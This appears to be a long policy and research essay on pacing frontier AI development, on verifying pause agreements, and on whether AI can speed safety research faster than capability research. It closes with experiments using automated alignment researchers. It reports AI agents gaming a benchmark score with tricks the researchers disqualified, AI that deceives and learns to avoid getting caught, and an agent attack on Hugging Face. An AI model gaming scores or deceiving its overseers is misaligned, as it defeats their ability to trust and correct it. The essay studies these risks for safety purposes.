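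Paul Christiano worries about theft and would pause algorithmic progress until companies have secured their research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants them to stop.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety research remains. The United States might manage the slowdown alone if that research takes a year or two, but China has to slow down too if it takes many years.

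In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

### How much time would the proposals gain?

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI R&D. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

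Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay a SAR by about two months and a TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months, if companies adopted it in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so they are not independent. By these estimates, the government that is three months short would have enough time if the point of no return came with a TED-AI, but not if it came with a SAR.

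A limit on compute could gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of compute used for capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In its example, a company uses 64% before the cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests that, political feasibility aside, the best policy might combine such a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, while more of the waiting period's benefits come in the long term.

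### Preparing in advance

The US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest order would make them use all their compute to serve customers. More refined rules need more preparation:

- Minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research (70% and 25% in their example) need auditors who can check how companies use their chips.
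- A rule that AI R&D may use only models at least nine months old needs someone to track which models do the research.
- A cap on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, needs assessors who can estimate that risk.

Preparation therefore matters more for slowing research while useful work continues than for stopping research altogether. Larsen and Dean want companies to start recording every job that runs on their chips, and to publish audited totals showing how much compute goes to capability research. A company could then prove to its rivals that it had slowed down. If a law later required companies to slow down, officials could write the rules faster because the auditing would already work.

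Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among Alan Chan's co-authors on GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.) The paper urges policymakers to prioritise three groups of measures:

- **Seeing what companies are doing.** Auditors would work inside the companies, which would have to report indicators much like those in the earlier table, such as how far AI has automated their research.
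- **Steering and constraining an intelligence explosion.** Governments would set safety requirements and a speed limit on capability growth, and prepare to shut down dangerous experiments. AI R&D would take place on isolated networks. Countries would share information about incidents and develop ways to verify an agreement before they needed one.
- **Preparing society.** Governments would write emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. Citizens and branches of government would get the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

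Better information would let people recognize the danger sooner, and emergency plans would let them respond faster, so both would help even if nobody slowed down AI development. But a plan for losing control of AI is useful only while people can still regain it.

### The case against slowing

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delayed such cures, people would die of diseases that AI could have cured.

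How much this should count depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to fewer deaths on average than raising the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who expects a year's delay to lower that risk by much less than one point therefore has a good reason to oppose the delay.

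A badly designed slowdown could also make things worse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing and expects the United States to try it. But he says nobody has worked out what it means in practice, so policymakers may adopt a flawed version.

A pause could leave society in a worse position if chips accumulate during it. Companies would resume with far more compute, and progress may then be faster than it would have been without the pause. The economist Li Gan has modeled how large this effect could be.

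### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan's three papers of November 2026 share a model of the period from an AC to a TED-AI. It makes these assumptions:

- At full speed, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months.
- Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.
- Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.
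- A full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A year of safety research at the usual share removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage.

The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as a scenario rather than as estimates. If a company uses x% of its compute for capability research, the takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

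Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because the company gets more chips while it works. The same growth also reduces the delay from a pause. If the company pauses for a year at the start and then resumes at full speed, it finishes in another 11 months, so the pause delays a TED-AI by only about five months. After a three-year pause, the takeoff would last less than four months. Institutions would have had three years to prepare, but would then have very little time to deal with anything they had missed.

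A company could avoid this by resuming more slowly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that after a one-year pause, the company could follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which would free more chips for safety research.

Companies have little reason to slow down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race for a commercial prize and finish the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Each company races anyway, because if it slowed down it could lose the prize, while its rivals would share the benefit of lower risk. If one company slows down alone, the others slow down only partially. The White House accord does not limit speed, so in the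 model the race stays as fast as before.

In the 69-month takeoff, only 0.06% of compute goes to capability research, so the common rule is almost a pause. If the rule bound only American companies, a foreign rival six months behind would overtake them after about 14 months.

### Would rivals catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also estimates the research lead at a few months. But the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. This is plausible because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

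| Proposal | Delay | Compared with a one-year catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two to five weeks | Much shorter |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Two to five months | Shorter |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year | About the same |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | One to two years | The same or longer |
| The slowdown Lifland thinks necessary | Many years | Much longer |

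The United States could probably adopt Amodei's waiting period without losing its lead, but the wait would not add the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Measures strong enough to add that much time might use up the whole lead. Lifland's slowdown is not feasible without China's agreement.

The comparison makes slowing look worse than it is, because a company that takes a year longer still makes progress during that year. Lifland and colleagues also expect a domestic slowdown to slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. The leader could cut its capability research to 0.85% of compute, take 47 months to finish the takeoff and still finish first.

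But finishing first would not make the world safe. The rival would be racing close behind with less safety research, and could cause the catastrophe itself. Gan compares several policies for the leader while the follower continues at full speed:

| The leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| 0.85% of compute for capability research | 72% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety research | 41% |
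| 12-month pause, with the freed compute used for safety research | 29% |
| Using only older models for AI R&D | 87% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |

The last two policies increase the risk because they slow the leader mostly at the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's waiting period works much like the older-models rule, so a wait long enough to matter could increase the risk too if China kept racing. An early pause does much better in the model, which favours the AI Futures Project's position.

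That result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches a TED-AI, perhaps because it can then stop the other country. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7%. If the other country still has to complete its own takeoff, the risk is 79%.

Parrack argues that the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If both companies used 64% of their compute for capability research and the American one cut its share to 15%, it would have about 0.8 times as much compute for that research as the Chinese company, and its research would be about 0.9 times as fast. A cap that gained about a year would therefore erase the American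 company's speed advantage but would not leave it far behind. China could do better by pooling its companies' compute, which is one of the objections Parrack considers.

Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or research secrets, so the better security Christiano demands would also help answer the objection about rivals. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of its research capacity, as chip restrictions might, adds only a little over a month. Amodei also supports chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

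### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If China and the United States agreed to pause, each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can go faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. By then the leader would still appear just as far ahead, but it would have less than half as long to discover the project and respond.

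Gan works out when this makes the agreement too expensive to police. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, because that is the difference between the payoffs from cooperating (2.5) and racing (1.0). With Gan's assumed costs, inspections exceed that limit when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause.

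The payoffs are illustrative, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would make an agreement last:

- If inspections cost half as much, both countries would keep paying for them until about month 32 of a three-year pause. If they cost twice as much, there would be no agreement at all.
- If the leader needed two months to restart its research after catching the other side, the limit would fall from 19 months to 11.
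- If both countries also committed to the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them, and the limit would rise to about 25 months.

A more equal rival would make an agreement harder. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for an agreement at the original inspection cost. Even when inspections are good enough to make cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success.

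The catch-up time falls only because compute keeps growing, so a verified freeze on compute would stop it from falling. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, Plan A, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. The pause would probably need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes, or a limit on new chips.

### What the extra time would be worth

A longer window reduces the risk only if people use it well, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how productive the research would have to be for a regulator to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival from catching up.

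Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, so the work would take about 17 months in total. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay, so there might be enough time.

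If safety research were only half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months, and no schedule would make it possible to keep both promises. They would take less than nine months if AI made the research twice as productive.

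## Could almost-AGI systems speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Many researchers hope that AI will itself do most of the safety research that remains. Their argument has four premises:

- Almost-AGI systems will arrive before any AI that could take over.
- They will be able to do useful safety research.
- Developers will be able to run very large numbers of them.
- Developers will assign enough of them to safety research.

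If all four are true, a few months could bring years of progress. People would only need to get useful work from systems about as capable as themselves, and those systems would help align the next generation, so nobody would have to know beforehand how to align a superintelligence.

The claim about numbers is the least doubtful. AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a company's chips can produce 10 million tokens a second, and the AI needs 100 tokens to do what a researcher does in a second. The chips could then do the work of 100,000 researchers at once. That would match a staff of 300,000, because people work about eight hours a day and chips can run all the time. If the AI needed 10,000 tokens, the figure would fall to 3,000. Even that would be a large staff for a field as small as alignment research, though copies of one model have the same blind spots.

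### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI adopted a version of this argument in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use large amounts of compute to run it at scale and align more capable systems step by step.

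The automated researcher would have to be aligned first. The team planned to use AI to help people judge work they couldn't easily evaluate alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check whether its methods detected them. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, the host summarised the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

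The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. That was a fixed amount, so it would have become a smaller share as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

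The plan's end is discouraging evidence about whether companies will assign resources to safety. It is little evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the models of 2024 were too weak to test the idea. The four years would have ended in July 2027, the same year Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case in *AI for AI safety*, based on two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the other, people use AI they can already run safely to improve their ability to handle the next, more capable system. The second loop has to outpace the first or help people restrain it.

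Carlsmith wants AI to test models, forecast risks and harden the world's computers against attack, but he considers automated alignment research its most important use. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on human labour, he expects systems to quickly become too capable to control unless people hold back capability research for a long time.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, he sees a case for slowing it in the sweet spot. Safety researchers could then spend a year's pause working with very capable AI, rather than the weaker AI they would have had in an earlier pause.

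He also gives reasons against delaying a slowdown. An early slowdown lets governments and companies practise, and may make a later one easier. If a company develops AI as fast as it can and promises to slow down at the last moment, others have reason to doubt that it will.

There might be no sweet spot, or AI might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. The idea of a sweet spot also treats ability as a single scale, though real systems are uneven. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training. The attack was far from a takeover, but an AI could become dangerous in one field while still a mediocre safety researcher.

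Some people reject using AI for alignment research because they think it will be unsafe or unhelpful until humans have made radical progress themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought as of early 2024 that even humans should not attempt alignment until their intelligence had been enhanced. That would take a long time, so their plan requires a long pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before seriously trying it, partly because a sustained global pause would be hard to achieve.

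### The work that AI doesn't speed up

However fast AI is, the work people must still do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of it 20 times as fast. That part now takes 4 days, but people still need 20 days for the rest. The project therefore takes 24 days, which is about 4.2 times as fast as before.

In general, if AI does a share f of the work k times as fast, the research speed-up is

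1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does that share 20 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, giving it more kinds of work helps more than making it faster. If AI does 80% of the work, making it infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.2 times to 5 times. Extending it to 95% of the work at its original speed would raise the speed-up to 10.3 times.

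Other sciences show how the work that AI speeds up less limits progress. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they now finish 40 hours' work in 33, they are about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made ideas and analysis easier to produce, so testing and checking held up more of the work. Codreanu told Annelies Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not do very well.

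AI has helped less with laboratory experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, but this limit mostly doesn't apply to AI safety, where most experiments run on computers. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could speed up each field. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except physical work. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions, and the study does not present them as forecasts.

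The same study found that scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they had ranked as most important. If alignment researchers are similar, AI may now be speeding up the parts of their work that matter less.

Better AI might also not remove some bottlenecks. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, discusses forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. These forecasts assume that AI ability is what limits alignment research, so safety work will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. The paper rejects that assumption and argues that automating the research faces structural barriers. For example, if nobody can agree on what would count as a solution, the share of the work that AI can do may stop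 growing, however capable the AI becomes.

### Why the ratio matters

A large speed-up in safety research isn't enough if capability research speeds up more. Suppose the point of no return is D years away at the old pace of capability progress. AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, and the people who could act already recognise the danger. The response window is then D/c years, and each of those years brings s years' worth of safety progress at the old pace. So

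response window = D ÷ c

safety progress in the window = D × s/c.

With D = 5, c = 5 and s = 3, institutions have one year to respond, while safety research makes three years of progress. If both speed-ups double, institutions have only six months, but safety research still makes three years of progress because it moves twice as fast for half as long.

| What AI does | c | s | Response window | Safety progress |
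|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up neither | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Speeds up only capability research | 5 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Speeds up safety research less | 5 | 3 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Speeds up both twice as much again | 10 | 6 | 6 months | 3 years |
| Speeds up both equally | 5 | 5 | 1 year | 5 years |
| Speeds up safety research more | 5 | 10 | 1 year | 10 years |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety research makes as much progress before dangerous AI arrives as it would have made without AI's help. So if that progress would have fallen short, it will still fall short unless the safety speedup, s, is larger than the capability speedup, c. A prediction that AI will make safety research five or ten times as fast therefore tells us little without an estimate of c.

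In this example, a government that needs 15 months to respond will be too late if c is above 4, however fast safety research goes. If solving alignment takes four years of research at the old pace, it won't be solved in time when s/c is below 0.8, even if the government is ready.

The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that some steps in safety research may not be able to go faster, such as watching how people use a system over several months. A result also helps only if developers adopt it before the deadline. Nobody knows the value of s either. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how fast its safety research was progressing.

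### Which kind of research would gain more?

The best reason to expect s to be larger than c is that capability progress depends heavily on compute. In Cotra's arithmetic, for example, making researchers nine times as productive makes algorithms improve three times as fast but only doubles the overall pace of capability progress.

Suppose AI also makes safety researchers nine times as productive. If their work depends on compute as much as research on algorithms does, it would go three times as fast. If compute accounts for only a fifth of their progress, their work would go nearly six times as fast. The ratio would then be between 1.5 and 2.9, well above 1. This comparison ignores the time people need to check AI's work.

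It is unclear how much compute safety research needs. A comment on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* suggests that much of it doesn't need a lot, since few safety experiments come close to the scale of training a leading model. If so, extra AI labour could help safety research more, even if companies gave most of their resources to capability research. But the same comment cites an Anthropic interpretability paper as a counter-example, and safety research on the largest models may need more compute as it becomes more ambitious.

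But capability research has clearer measures of success. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. They have to judge alignment by human opinion, which can be wrong. Developers can also retry a failed capability experiment, but might not recover from an alignment failure. Both differences make capability research easier to automate.

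Capability research's advantage here is real but limited. Capability researchers also struggle to judge in advance which large training run will succeed, and many everyday safety tasks, such as catching planted sabotage, have clear scores. AI would probably help least with conceptual safety questions, where people can't easily tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

Companies also decide which research gets the AI labour. The essay itself argues that they will use AI researchers much as they use human ones, with almost all working on capability and a few on safety. The leading company may promise to switch its AI workforce to alignment once it reaches human-level AI, but by then a rival will probably be only a few months behind, so the company will have the same reason to keep racing as it has today. What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team supports this argument.

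### Would the help come too late?

Critics of automated alignment research think AI will get good at alignment and capability research at about the same time. They argue that people do most of the work on any task until AI is about as good at it as they are. Takeoff begins when AI reaches that point in AI research. Alignment research requires similar skills, so AI would take over its hard parts only when takeoff was already under way.

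The ratio shows how much progress safety research loses when AI starts helping it later than capability research. Suppose D is 5 and AI makes capability research five times as fast throughout. Suppose also that AI doesn't help safety research until four-fifths of the capability progress has happened, and then makes it five times as fast too. The first stage lasts about ten months, and safety research makes about ten months of progress. The second lasts just over two months, and it makes another year of progress. Safety research gains 1.8 years in total, instead of the 5 it would have gained with equal help from the start.

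The simplest reply is that AI doesn't take over research in one step. If it does half the work in both fields before takeoff, it can make both nearly twice as fast. But the ratio of the safety speedup (s) to the capability speedup (c) stays at 1, so the total amount of safety research done before takeoff doesn't increase. The reply is stronger if a leading company deliberately uses its AI for alignment rather than capability research, or if takeoff needs much more compute than the most useful alignment work. Either could raise s while c stayed low.

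AI systems short of AGI already help with safety research. Given a description and some human supervision, current models can code an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to help interpret other models' internals even before coding agents became popular in late 2025.

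Critics can accept this and still think the important help will come too late. The most dangerous problems may stay hidden until AI is powerful, so experiments with weaker systems would miss them. Almost-AGI systems could do much of the work in time if alignment mainly needs many more experiments like today's, but the critics are probably right if it needs a new theory that only an AGI could find.

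### Leaving safety work until the end

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, uses the term "endgame safety" for safety work that people leave until powerful AI exists or is about to. Some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can test an AGI's code before it is written. Byrnes criticises two conclusions that people draw from this in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*.

One argument is that the endgame should start soon so that researchers can get on with the important work. Byrnes answers that this would be like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for several years and then waking them. They could use those years for research and still do the endgame work later.

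The other is that resources should wait for the endgame, because researchers will know more by then. Byrnes agrees that they will have better information, but expects them to be worse off in other ways:

- **They will be in a hurry.** If they don't deploy their AGI soon, someone less careful probably will.
- **Some work can't go ten times as fast with ten times as many people.** New concepts may take years to develop, and more years to win over other experts.
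- **Tools and infrastructure take time.** People have to design, build, test and repair them.
- **Seeing a failure doesn't show how to fix it.** Researchers might catch an AI deceiving them, then train it in a way that only makes it better at not getting caught.
- **The answer may be to start again.** If the whole approach to building AGI is wrong, nobody will have time to replace it.

AI labour would weaken some of these points. Copies of a trained model need no recruitment or training, and they could write software tools quickly. They might also develop concepts faster, because each copy can think faster than a person. But people would still need time to understand and accept the results. If the correct conclusion were that a company should abandon its most valuable product, faster research wouldn't necessarily make its executives accept that any sooner.

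A comment on Byrnes's post gives a reason to prefer an early endgame anyway. If only three companies have the best models and one cares mostly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will be safety research. If the endgame starts two years later and five less cautious companies have caught up, the share may fall to an eighth. The figures are invented and assume that a company with a reputation for safety would give nearly all its AI labour to safety research. Outsiders don't know how even Anthropic divides its compute, because the company dropped that part of METR's assessment.

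Another argument for an early endgame is that it would leave fewer spare chips for a sudden acceleration. Byrnes finds this argument fragile because it requires people to guess which bottlenecks will matter on the way to AGI. He also thinks there is already enough compute for a fast takeoff once someone knows how to build AGI. His conclusion seems right even if AI does most of the later research, because safety work done now adds to the total amount of safety research without making takeoff faster.

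### When the need for safety work peaks

The "safety tax", the extra effort developers must put into safety to keep the risk acceptable, also changes as AI improves. It depends partly on whether AI speeds up safety research or capability research more.

Suppose a company is safe enough if it spends 10% of its research budget on safety and 90% on capability. AI then makes each dollar of capability research five times as productive, but each dollar of safety research only twice as productive. To keep the same balance between safety and capability progress, the company has to spend 2.5 times as much on safety as before for every dollar it spends on capability, which raises safety's share of the budget from 10% to about 22%. If AI instead made safety research five times as productive and capability research only twice as productive, a share of about 4% would be enough.

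The necessary safety tax, meaning the extra effort needed to make AI safe, arguably peaks in the middle of a takeoff, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Early AGI is about as capable as a person, so it would struggle to build an independent power base or hide inside a company that was looking for it. Strong superintelligence would be far more dangerous if misaligned, but by then researchers and earlier AI systems may have worked out how to build AI that is safe by design, so using those methods might take little extra effort.

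Progress in different fields could also diverge most during the middle period. Before then, automation spreads only as fast as people can develop it, and afterwards AI may be good enough to automate any field its developers choose. During the middle period, AI might be superhuman at improving algorithms but still poor at the philosophical judgement that some alignment work needs. So s/c could be lowest when developers need the most safety research.

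The first and last periods in this picture are both uncertain. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to assume that systems below AGI can do little damage, and a large number of early AGIs could do more than any one person. The low tax in the last period helps only if people survive the middle one. A government that accepts this picture should prepare to slow AI down during the middle period, and should start earlier, while progress still leaves enough time to negotiate.

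### What would raise the ratio?

Slowing capability research raises s/c, the ratio of the safety speedup to the capability speedup, and gives institutions more time. If c falls from 5 to 2.5 while s stays at 3, the response window doubles to two years, and safety progress in that window doubles to six years' worth at the original pace. But s would probably fall somewhat too because, as Carlsmith notes, safety researchers would have to wait longer for better AI.

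Moving even a small share of compute from capability to safety research can have a large effect. Suppose the racing company in Gan's model cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 40% and raised safety research from 5% to 15%. If the speed of each kind of research grows with the square root of its compute, capability research would slow by about 11% and safety research would speed up by about 73%. The ratio of safety speed to capability speed would nearly double. In the five-year example, safety progress would rise from 3 years to 5.8, while the response window would grow by less than two months.

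A government could require such a change. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the United States should do if it took over AGI development. One recommendation is a plan to use automated researchers to improve safety as well as capability. A board would set firm limits on the AI's authority, and the project would increase oversight as AI sped up the work.

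Researchers can also prepare projects that AI could finish later. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theoretical work can be worth starting even if people would need decades to complete it. A half-finished research programme gives later AI systems something specific to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters.

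Commenters on the post raise several difficulties. Company leaders might not assign AI to a project they don't respect. Outside researchers could pursue it with publicly available models, but they might lack the compute or have access only to older models. If progress were very fast, a 90-day delay in access could leave them with much less capable models. One commenter guesses that short timelines make such theoretical research about ten times less useful, and warns that a mistaken theory could lead the AI in the wrong direction.

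Because AI speeds up some tasks more than others, the order of work matters too. People could postpone projects that mainly need a lot of programming, since AI will soon make programming much faster, and work first on questions AI still handles badly. The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa recommends that funders stop paying for the capacity to run experiments and invest in senior researchers with good research taste. In the bottleneck formula, those researchers do the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. The advice could backfire if the field stopped training junior researchers and later ran out of senior ones.

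Finally, developers can choose which abilities to train first. Finding errors in arguments, forecasting risks and detecting sabotage would be useful for safety. Carlsmith considers forecasting a promising place to start because people can score predictions and use the scores for training. But most abilities that help safety research also help capability research. Suppose a better coding model raises s from 3 to 4 and c from 5 to 8. Safety researchers would get more done each month, but the safety progress made before the point of no return would fall from 3 years to 2.5.

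## What has AI contributed to safety research so far?

AI companies and universities have begun testing whether AI agents can do safety research. So far the agents have done best on problems where people had already defined a score for measuring success, and have been less reliable when the work required judging what the results meant.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI becomes more capable than people, they will have to train it without always knowing whether its answers are right. Researchers study this problem by letting a small model stand in for the people. The small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the stronger model achieves:

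performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If it learns from the teacher instead and is right 70% of the time, it scores 0.5.

In April 2026 a team at Anthropic gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. The models they trained had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

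The comparison is biased towards the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them adapt their methods to the test. They were not much cheaper than people, since 112 hours of human work would cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later experiment.

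The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried just one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly. But a method that works only on small models would do little to make a dangerous model safer.

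Human researchers chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without this, the agents settled on similar ideas and did much worse. The researchers also had to check for cheating. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to give that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified entries like this, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

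### Fixing ten known faults

A second experiment was closer to how companies train models to behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

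Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could train a small model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip, then test it on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. The team rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

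For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's headline figures for deception also make the difference look larger than it was. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

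Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents either. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read a survey of the published research on each fault, so one more idea may have added little. The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods used the same published approach.

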